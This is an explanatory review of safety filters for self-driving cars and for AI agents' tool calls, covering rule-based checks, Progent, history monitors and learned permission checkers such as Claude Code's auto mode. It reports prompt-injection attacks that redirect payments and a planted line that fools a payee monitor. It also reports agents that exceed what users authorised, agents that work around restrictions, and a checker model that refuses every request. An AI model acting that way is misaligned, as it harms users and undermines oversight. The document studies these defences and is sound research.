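In 2023, a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model beat learned planners in nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates driving from recorded traffic. It generated several possible paths, scored each one with hand-written rules and followed the best. NAVSIM, a later benchmark, uses this kind of scoring to grade learned planners.

*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) gives the formula for the first version of NAVSIM:

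score = collision × road × (5 × progress + 5 × time margin + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1. The collision term falls to zero if the car causes a collision, and the road term falls to zero if it leaves the drivable area. The time margin reflects how close the car comes to a collision. A path with 0.8 for progress and 1 for everything else scores 11/12, or about 92 out of 100. If the same path runs over a kerb, it scores zero regardless of progress.

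The benchmark's second version adds penalties for driving in the wrong direction and running red lights. *MomADv2* (2026) explains that this version also ignores a violation if the human driver in the recording committed the same one, perhaps to get round a parked van. Without this exception, the rules would penalise some reasonable driving. A filter in a moving car can't use the exception, because it has no recording of what a human did next.

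For the same reason, a car can't calculate its own NAVSIM score on the road. The benchmark compares each path with what the surrounding traffic did next, but the car has to choose a path before that happens. A *learned trajectory scorer* is a network that estimates the score of each candidate path from what the car can observe now. It is trained on scores calculated with the written rules.

Such a scorer needs examples of bad paths, which recordings of competent drivers rarely contain. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) creates them by shifting the human driver's path sideways, forward and back, in steps that suit the scene. A scorer trained on these paths improved the results of an otherwise unchanged planner, and most of the gain came from the safety terms.

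### What happens when traffic reacts

High NAVSIM scores don't ensure good driving in a simulator where each action affects what happens next. *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents RFWorld, a system with a learned scorer that reached 90.5 out of 100 on NAVSIM. It averaged 99.0 on the collision term, which still means a penalty in more than a hundred of the benchmark's 12,146 scenes. On Bench2Drive, where the car's actions do affect what happens next, RFWorld succeeded in only 31% of runs, slightly better than the systems it was compared with. The two benchmarks contain different scenes, so the drop has more than one possible cause, but a test that scores one planned path at a time can't measure how small errors build up.

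*Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) tested learned selection in simulators of this kind. In one test, a learned model chose among eight candidate paths from Alpamayo 1.5, Nvidia's driving model, in 100 scenes. The average score rose by 0.05 with one camera and by 0.03 with four. The car made more progress and left the road less often, but it collided slightly more often with both camera set-ups. The other test used a different planner in 280 safety-relevant scenarios, and the success rate rose from 29.4% to 31.1%.

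The average can therefore rise even as the most serious error increases. The learned model in these tests ranks the available paths and picks one, but a safety filter must also be able to reject them all. To turn the ranking into a filter, a developer would need a separate estimate of collision risk and a threshold for rejecting paths.

A written check can also improve a learned planner. *DriveSafer* (2026) compares the planned path with a map and finds another path if the first would leave the drivable area. This check and changes to the planner's training together raised its NAVSIM score by 2.2 points to 90.3, close to RFWorld's 90.5. The similar scores don't show that the two kinds of check are equally good, because the underlying planners differ and the new training accounts for part of DriveSafer's gain. The map check also has an advantage on NAVSIM, which tests for the same boundary.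 A fair comparison would measure both checks' miss rates and false-block rates on the same candidate paths.

### How Waymo divides the work

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It has described its system in two posts, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The table summarises that description.

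| Part | Where it works | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | In the car | Proposes paths with a generative model |
| Validation layer | In the car | Checks every proposed path and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision |
| Critic | On driving logs and in simulation | Flags poor driving, so that Waymo can retrain and retest the Driver |

The Critic is a learned model that evaluates driving, but in this description it cannot stop a moving car, and only the validation layer is a safety filter.

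It is hard to tell from Waymo's posts whether the validation layer uses written constraints, learned ones or both. Waymo says the layer checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws, which sounds like a set of written rules. But it also calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. The layer may resemble Claude Code's auto mode, in which people write the rules and a model decides whether an action breaks them. Waymo calls the layer a "hard backstop", but doesn't explain whether, after a path is rejected, the car brakes, follows a prepared emergency path or gets another proposal from the Driver.

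Waymo also calls the validation layer independent, but the 2025 post describes a single foundation model that generates both the car's paths and signals for validating them. If the validation layer relies on those signals, a pedestrian the model fails to detect could be missing from both the plan and the check.

Waymo reports more than 100 million driverless miles with less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers would have had. This result is for the whole system, and neither post gives the validation layer's miss rate, false-block rate or intervention rate.

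Deaths are much harder to measure than injuries because they are rarer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and argue that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Proving that by driving alone would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. Waymo announced a total of 200 million miles in August 2026, less than 1% of that distance. Mobileye argued for a written safety model, RSS, because this much testing is impractical. In the design Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose, a learned function ranks at most 10,000 possible trajectories, and RSS limits what the car may do.

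Other companies are relying more on a single network. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" systems that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had tried such systems and found that they did not meet its safety standard on their own. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has the longest record of driverless operation. Thirumalai's statement is a competitor's judgement, and the article gives no test results to support it.

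### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

In Texas, a driver who meets a stopped school bus with flashing red lights must stop and stay stopped. The rule is short and easy to write as code, yet Waymo's cars repeatedly broke it in Austin starting in September 2025.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, Waymo reported that its cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. It said a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

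On this account, responding to priority vehicles and remaining stopped were both reasonable aims, but they came into conflict. The feature for priority vehicles predated the August release and had not caused this behaviour before, but the new predictions triggered the feature when the car should have stayed still. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles to give priority to remaining stopped. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

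An action mask that forbade moving while the bus's signals were active would have kept the car in place, regardless of what the car predicted about the bus. But the mask would have worked only if the car knew the signals were active, and an incident two months later shows how that condition can fail.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

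In this case a human gave the car a false fact, which is a grounding failure. A written rule that relied on the assistant's answer would also have let the car go. But the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and the car's question doesn't show what its own sensors had detected. In the recall report, the field for the cause of the defect is blank, although Waymo describes the mechanism elsewhere on the form. Neither document says whether the validation layer checked the paths that took the cars past the buses, so the record doesn't establish whether the layer lacked the rule, had the wrong facts or let something else override the rule.

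It is also unclear whether the update solved the problem. The Austin school district had already documented 19 incidents by 24 November 2025, according to an email to Waymo from NHTSA's Tanya Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. The regulator said that most of the incidents it was reviewing happened after Waymo had finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and will examine what caused these later incidents. Waymo says that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. Citations are an incomplete measure, because the police don't see every violation. For example,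 Waymo's own monitoring detected the first incident that the company traced to the August software, which happened on 22 September 2025 and led to no citation.

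## How do written rules for tool calls work, and what do they miss?

Written rules are easier to check for tool calls than for driving, where they depend on sensors for facts such as whether a school bus's lights are flashing. A tool call reaches the filter as a function name with named arguments, which code can read exactly. Written rules for tool calls differ mainly in how much information they use beyond the function name.

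Suppose an employee asks an office agent to pay this month's £480 invoice from a printing company. The agent should call `send_money` with the company's account number and an amount of £480. Each rule in the table stops a bad call that the rules above it would allow.

| What the rule checks | Example rule | Bad call it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | The agent may use only `read_inbox`, `get_transactions` and `send_money` | Changing the account's password |
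| Arguments | No payment may exceed £500 | Paying £4,800 instead of £480 |
| Current database state | The accounts must show an unpaid invoice for this amount | Paying the same invoice twice |
| Earlier calls | An earlier search of past transactions must have returned the payee's account number | Paying £480 to an account number that an attacker put in an email |

The first two rules need only the call itself. The third needs access to the company's accounts, and the fourth needs a reliable record of what the agent has done so far.

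### Tool names and arguments

A list of permitted tool names can't distinguish two uses of the same tool. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo, a benchmark for *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. A user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The agent needs to raise a standing order from 1,100 to 1,200, but planted text in the notice tells it to redirect the standing order for a Spotify subscription to the attacker's account. Both changes call `update_scheduled_transaction`, so the list has to permit both or neither.

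A rule can distinguish such calls by their arguments, for example by allowing changes only to the rent order. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system built on rules of this kind. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments, such as an exact value, a numerical limit or a text pattern. Code applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, the agent then receives a message explaining the refusal and can try something else.

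People can't write a separate policy for every user request, so a language model writes one from the request, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have changed. That first policy is often too narrow. If the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email from Alice, the policy can at first allow only a search for that email. Once the agent has read the list, it may need to read other messages and post a summary on Slack. The model therefore proposes updates to the policy as new information arrives, but some of that information may come from an attacker.

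Progent handles this risk with an SMT solver, a program that can decide whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one would not. Lowering a payment limit from £500 to £300 allows no new calls, so the change takes effect automatically. Raising the limit from £500 to £800 would allow a payment of £600, so it needs approval. An update that lowers the limit but adds a payee also needs approval, because it would allow payments to someone new. The set of permitted calls therefore cannot grow without approval, even if planted text has manipulated the output of the model that writes the policy.

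Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, while the agent remained about as good at its tasks. On ASB, a second benchmark, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, however, the system approved every proposed expansion, to imitate a careless user. The guarantee that permissions only shrink therefore had no effect, and the results mostly show that the model wrote good policies. Without any updates, the first policy reduced the share on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

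*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results could lead the update step to relax those policies. The solver prevents the second problem as long as somebody refuses the bad expansions. The first problem remains because the policy may be too loose, even though code enforces it exactly. For the rent task, Sharma and colleagues found that Progent's policy would also have let the agent set the rent to 0.01.

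### Checks against the database

Some rules depend on facts that aren't in the tool call. An airline may decide whether to cancel a booking based on the fare, the timing, the customer's insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. A rule that checks only the booking number can't account for these facts.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied this problem on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. The agent is told to follow the airline's written policy, but the tools don't enforce it. For example, the cancellation tool will cancel a booking even when the policy forbids it. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

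Four small hand-written checks, called gates, run before any change to the database. Each gate reads the proposed call and the current records, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. The table shows how often each gate blocked a call and how often the block was correct, meaning that the benchmark's reference solution doesn't make that call either.

| Gate | What it blocks | Interventions | Correct |
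|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that isn't eligible | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read before write | Changing a record the agent hasn't read in this session | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage | Charging wrongly for bags, or removing bags against policy | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

Over 50 tasks with five runs each, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. The 95% confidence interval for this gain is wide, from 4 to 21 percentage points. But a second set of 15 runs per task gave almost the same result, with success rising from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate intervened, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, success rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance.

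In Ray's trial, a strict gate made agents complete fewer tasks. The airline gates had the opposite effect because a forbidden change to the database alone was enough to fail the task. Blocking the change let the agent try again, and the rejection message included the reason. Reddy and colleagues did not measure how much of the gain came from the message, or whether stating the rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions would have worked as well. They also tested the gates on the same 50 tasks they used to write them. The second set of runs rules out random variation as the explanation for the gain, but it doesn't show that the gates would help as much on new tasks.

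The cancellation gate accounts for nearly all of the improvement. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so at most once in 16. The gate checks the request against the booking record, so what the customer says doesn't affect the result.

The baggage gate is just as deterministic and easy to read, but 40 of its 42 interventions blocked a change that the reference solution makes. Reddy and colleagues also tested a set of five gates and removed them one at a time. Removing the cancellation gate lowered success, and removing any of the other four raised it. Some of these differences may be noise, because success rose even without the passenger gate, which had been right all nine times. Still, a developer who installed the baggage gate without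 auditing it would have a rule that repeats the same mistake whenever the same situation comes up.

An agent can still fail a task after a gate correctly blocks a call. In another task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent's calls, and the agent never found a permitted alternative and failed all five runs.

With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model that OpenAI has since replaced, the gates raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%. This evidence is weaker because each task had only five runs, there was no second set, and the confidence interval for the gain starts at 0.4 points. The gates intervened in 43 of the 250 runs, so the stronger model still attempted changes the policy forbids. On three tasks the gates intervened and the success rate fell, which suggests a set of gates chosen for one model may block too much for another.

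Gates add little where the tools already enforce the policy. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the cancellation tool rejects the call if an order is no longer pending, and the agent gets an error it can respond to. On eight of these tasks, adding gates reduced successful runs from 40 to 37 out of 64, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a coding mistake that made one gate block corrected calls the tool would have accepted. Reddy and colleagues conclude that developers should skip redundant gates or build the rules into the tools.

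If one of the airline gates crashes, the call goes through. The researchers chose this design so that faulty gates wouldn't block legitimate work. But a missing field in a booking record could then crash the eligibility check and let a forbidden cancellation run. That may be acceptable in a benchmark, though for bank transfers a developer would probably want a crashed gate to refuse the call and alert someone.

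### Rules about earlier calls

Two runs can use the same database and end in the same kind of call, and differ only in the steps that led to it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two AgentDojo runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the first run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the transaction list confirms the supplier's account number. In the second, an attacker requests a payment by email, and the account number appears only in that email.

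Rule systems such as Progent and AgentSpec mainly examine the call in hand. Progent can use what the agent has learned, but only if a model rewrites the policy at each stage. A history-dependent rule needs no rewriting. For every payee *p*, it requires

transfer(*p*) → ◆ known_payee(*p*)

where ◆ means "at some earlier point". A transfer to *p* is permitted only if account data had already identified *p* as a sender or recipient. The formula belongs to metric first-order temporal logic, which extends the temporal logic of the water-tank shield with variables such as *p* and with time limits.

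Kekatos and colleagues gave such rules to MonPoly, an existing monitoring program, and used it to check recorded runs of GPT-4o. The results show when a rule would have flagged a run, but not how the agent would have reacted to being blocked.

| Suite | Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Any payment needs earlier approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking | The payee must appear in earlier account data | 70.0% | 24.0% |
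| Office work | Sending or sharing anything needs earlier approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office work | The recipient must appear in earlier directory data | 39.2% | 10.9% |

Checking the payee's history nearly halved the false alarms in banking and missed only a few more attacks. It still flagged 6 of 25 harmless banking runs. That sample is small, but few businesses would accept a filter that stopped close to a quarter of legitimate jobs. Some false alarms are hard to avoid because people do sometimes pay new suppliers.

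The approval rules did worse because AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals. The user sends one message at the start of each run and has no later chance to approve anything, so the rules flagged every payment, just as a list of forbidden tool names would. In recordings from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, the agent has to ask before it changes a record, and 52.5% of runs contain explicit permission before the change. An approval rule is therefore useful only in a product that gives the user a chance to approve actions.

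A gate with access to the bank's records could check for a known payee without any history. It needs history for facts that no database stores, such as whether and when the user approved this particular payment. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that permits a data export only within 24 hours of consent. On logs they made up, MonPoly accepted an export made 12 hours after consent and flagged one made 48 hours after.

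A rule of this kind also gives attackers a new target. The first version of the payee check accepted any account number that appeared in text formatted like account data. The researchers added one such line, naming the attacker, to the runs that the rule had flagged. This cleared 94% of the flagged banking runs and 99% of the flagged office runs. The code treated the planted line as a bank record, so the attack did not need to fool a language model.

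The fix was to count an account number as known only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had made. The planted lines then cleared none of the flagged runs, and the rates in the table stayed the same. The two versions of the rule behave identically when there is no attacker, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the weakness. An attacker who controls the lookup tool or can forge a lookup could still defeat the stronger version.

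Even simple history rules need a way to recognise what each call does. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools by keywords in their names, and at first treated the letters "ack" as a sign of approval, which also matched unrelated Slack tools. After they corrected this and a similar error, their five general rules flagged 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks, up from 61.6%.

### How allow rules widen in use

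The rules in a benchmark stay fixed, but in daily use a narrow rule interrupts people, and the easiest way to stop the interruptions is to allow more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written at least one rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

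Many of these rules permit far more than they appear to. `Bash(python:*)` allows any command that starts with `python`. But Python is an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives, so the agent can use it to delete a folder, read a password file or upload data. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command, and that another 43% have interpreter rules that allow nearly as much. It is unclear whether these percentages are of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule has let the agent run almost any command; otherwise, about half have.

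Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. It published these figures to explain why it was making its learned checker the default, so it had a reason to emphasise the weakness of hand-written rules. The figures measure people's settings, not how often a broad rule led to damage.

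The problem is hard to solve by writing the rules more carefully. If a rule permits only a project's test command, an agent that can edit the tests can still use that command to run any code. A rule that forbids particular commands leaves other routes open, such as the office agent's deletion script. Agents sometimes take such routes. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data.

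In Anthropic's auto mode, Claude Code ignores any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because the commands it allows would otherwise skip the learned checker. Narrower rules still apply before the checker runs.

### Intent, consent and content

The printing company's invoice could satisfy all four rules in the first table even if the employee meant to dispute it. The call, the accounts and the record of earlier calls would look the same either way. Verifying the rules by machine wouldn't help, since a proof covers only the facts that the rules mention. Shi and colleagues describe a related attack in which planted text persuades an agent to choose the attacker's product from several that the user would accept. Progent can't stop this attack because the task permits every call the agent makes.

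Consent is easier to write into a rule, provided the user gives it in a fixed form. Kekatos and colleagues propose tying each approval to an exact payee and amount, which a confirmation button could record. But people usually give consent in ordinary language, and code has no exact test for what "clean up old branches" covers. The researchers ran into this problem when they searched for approvals in the user messages of STAC, a collection of 483 attacks whose steps look harmless individually. A loose keyword search found permission in 70 of them and a stricter search in 39. Only three contained permission before the harmful step.

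Rules also miss harm that depends on content, such as the personal data in Ray's email example. Kekatos and colleagues ran their five general rules on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, so they barely separated the two. Most of the unsafe records involve leaked private information, false claims or dangerous advice, where the calls look ordinary and the harm is in the wording.

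## How often do learned permission checkers err, and why?

A learned permission checker can judge whether a loosely worded request covers a particular command, but it is sometimes wrong. Its error rate depends heavily on how clearly the user stated the limits of the task. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, especially Claude Code's auto mode, for which Anthropic and outside researchers have published error rates.

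### How auto mode decides

Auto mode became the default for Claude Code's individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Anthropic's documentation lists, in order, the steps auto mode follows to handle a tool call.

| Step | Calls it applies to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| User's own rules | Calls that match a deny, ask or narrow allow rule | Claude Code blocks the call, asks the user or runs it |
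| Exemptions | Read-only calls, and edits to files in the project folder, except some protected files | The call runs without review |
| Fast stage | Everything else, such as shell commands and web requests | The checker gives a one-word answer. The call runs unless the checker flags it |
| Reasoning stage | Calls that the fast stage flagged | The checker reasons about the call, then allows or blocks it |

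Both stages use the same input and almost the same prompt, but the fast stage has an instruction to lean towards blocking. Most calls pass the fast stage, so auto mode seldom spends time and money on the reasoning stage. Project edits skip both stages because developers usually keep projects under version control, where they can review and undo changes.

The checker receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It does not receive the tool results or the agent's own comments. The comments are withheld because a persuasive but mistaken explanation could mislead the checker too. When Anthropic added the comments and results, the checker became worse at catching *overeager* actions, in which the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. Giving it only the tool calls produced the lowest miss rate of the combinations Anthropic tried,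 but the checker then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Anthropic has since restored some of the missing facts. When a command would discard any unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code now looks for such changes itself and passes the result to the checker.

The block rules are either hard or soft. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a user's request can't override a hard rule, such as the built-in one against sending private data outside. A request can override a soft rule only if it describes the exact action. For example, "clean up the repo" doesn't permit a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

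A user can also set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push". The checker rereads the conversation at every call and doesn't store the limit separately. If Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message, the limit is lost. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for any limit that must hold.

When the checker blocks a call, the agent receives a reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A wrong block therefore usually leads to one retry rather than ending the task, which makes false blocks much easier to tolerate.

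### The developers' own measurements

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for the fast stage alone and for the two stages together.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

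A call runs if either stage allows it, so the reasoning stage can only remove blocks. On the real calls, it cleared about 810 of the 850 the fast stage had flagged, leaving 40 false blocks. It also cleared about one in nine of the overeager actions the fast stage had caught.

The 17% miss rate corresponds to about nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains no harm that everyone overlooked, because Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later.

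Even with a false-block rate of 0.4%, most of the calls a checker blocks can be harmless. If 20 in 10,000 calls were dangerous, as in the earlier base-rate example, the checker would block about 17 of them along with 40 harmless ones.

Most of the misses Anthropic examined were the cases of misread consent mentioned earlier. For example, the checker could treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force push, or one earlier approval as permission for every similar action. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the checker's prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

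OpenAI's figures for Codex look similar. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 internal actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The checker approves 713 of the other 720 and rejects seven. After those rejections, Codex finds a safer way to continue in four cases and stops to ask the user in three.

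The Codex checker missed about 10% of synthetic overeager actions. It agreed with users on 99.1% of the real requests they had approved, but this amounts to a false-block rate of 0.9% only if the users were right to approve those requests. Trębacz and colleagues say that the system shouldn't be treated as a security guarantee, and that they don't expect checkers of this kind to provide deterministic guarantees.

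### Comparison with human approval

Users often approve requests without much thought. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. To test how well people catch dangerous commands, it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor in 2026 to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. It also gave these commands to auto mode.

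| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate didn't change.

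This is good evidence that frequent prompts are a weak safeguard when people work through them routinely, but much weaker evidence about careful reviewers. The testers were working on someone else's project and had nothing to lose, whereas a developer about to change a live customer database has a strong reason to read the command. Anthropic has said that auto mode is arguably a step backward for people who carefully check every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

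The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so judging them required little knowledge of what the user had authorised, while most of auto mode's real misses involve such knowledge. Anthropic gives no false-block rate for either side of this experiment, even though a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and found it in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

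In another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to plant hostile instructions succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. However, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models averaged only 0.09% even with permission checks turned off, so auto mode could prevent very little. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often, and Codex's checker reduced their success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result. Attackers who study a checker and adapt to it may succeed more often than the fixed attacks in such tests.

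### Requests with unstated limits

Learned permission checkers err far more often when a request makes the goal clear but doesn't specify the limits. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode on 128 such requests from software operations. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that were out of scope.

One cause was the exemption for project edits, which let 93 of the 253 actions skip the checker. In clean-up tasks, when the expected command wasn't available, agents often edited the files that record the system's state instead. The miss rate on those tasks was 92.9%.

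The checker also did badly on the 160 actions that reached it. It blocked 29.7% of the out-of-scope actions and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, so a block was not evidence that an action was out of scope. Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17% because the workloads differed.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests newer versions of three products on the same 128 requests. The requests are to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete branches or leftover files. Each has an answer key that defines which objects the agent may change, and an action that targets anything else counts as out of scope.

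| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

For each product, the difference between the block rates for out-of-scope and authorised actions could be due to chance. The table can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged only its own agent's actions. On ordinary banking and Slack tasks from AgentDojo, the false-block rates were about 12% for Claude Code, 0.7% for Codex and 13% for Qwen Code. Claude Code's rate was about thirty times the 0.4% that Anthropic measured on its staff's work, so false-block rates also depend on the workload.

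The miss rates are high because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files from a certain range of tickets. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's file, and the checker approved it.

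It is debatable whether this counts as an error by the checker. The deletion might well have harmed the colleague, but nobody could have worked out the rule from the request. The most a checker could do is recognise that the request is unclear and have the agent ask.

Agents tend to guess when they could ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on vague instructions for 69 types of operations task and found that they crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. The agents acted much worse when the target was unclear, and they were barely less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake could do widespread damage.

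Yang and colleagues also found that vaguer requests led to more out-of-scope proposals. At most 3% of requests that named their target led to one. With the vaguest wording, the share was 31% for Claude Code and Qwen Code and 75% for Codex.

### What happens when the user states the rules

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the missing rules. For one clean-up task, the sentence limited deletion to files in the development environment that belonged to a user called Alex and to the project's login component. It described the permitted files but didn't list them. The researchers sent the recorded actions to each checker again, with and without the added sentence, but didn't run the actions.

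| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, rules stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Unlike a change of threshold, stating the rules reduced both kinds of error, because it gave the checker information it had lacked. The fall in false blocks for Codex is the only change in the table that could plausibly be due to chance. (The range for Codex's misses covers two runs.)

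The first column differs slightly from the previous table because a checker's decision on the same action can vary between runs. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

The added sentence also changed what the agents did. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with each product, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Qwen Code still left many tasks unfinished, partly because it kept trying to write to a memory file without permission.

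This fits the paired tests by Qu and colleagues, in which removing the statement of scope raised the share of overstepping runs by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points for every model they ran in more than one product. Much of the benefit of clear rules may therefore come from the agent overstepping less often, before the checker judges any action.

### Stronger models and more information

To test whether a more capable checker would infer what the user meant, Yang and colleagues sent the original requests to a stronger model from each product's developer. Misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code.

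Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24 with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, because the model refused to answer all 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage. Claude Code blocks an action when its checker gives no verdict. The same refusals raised false blocks in the AgentDojo tasks from 23 to 134 of 224 authorised actions, so the model stopped more actions without judging them any better.

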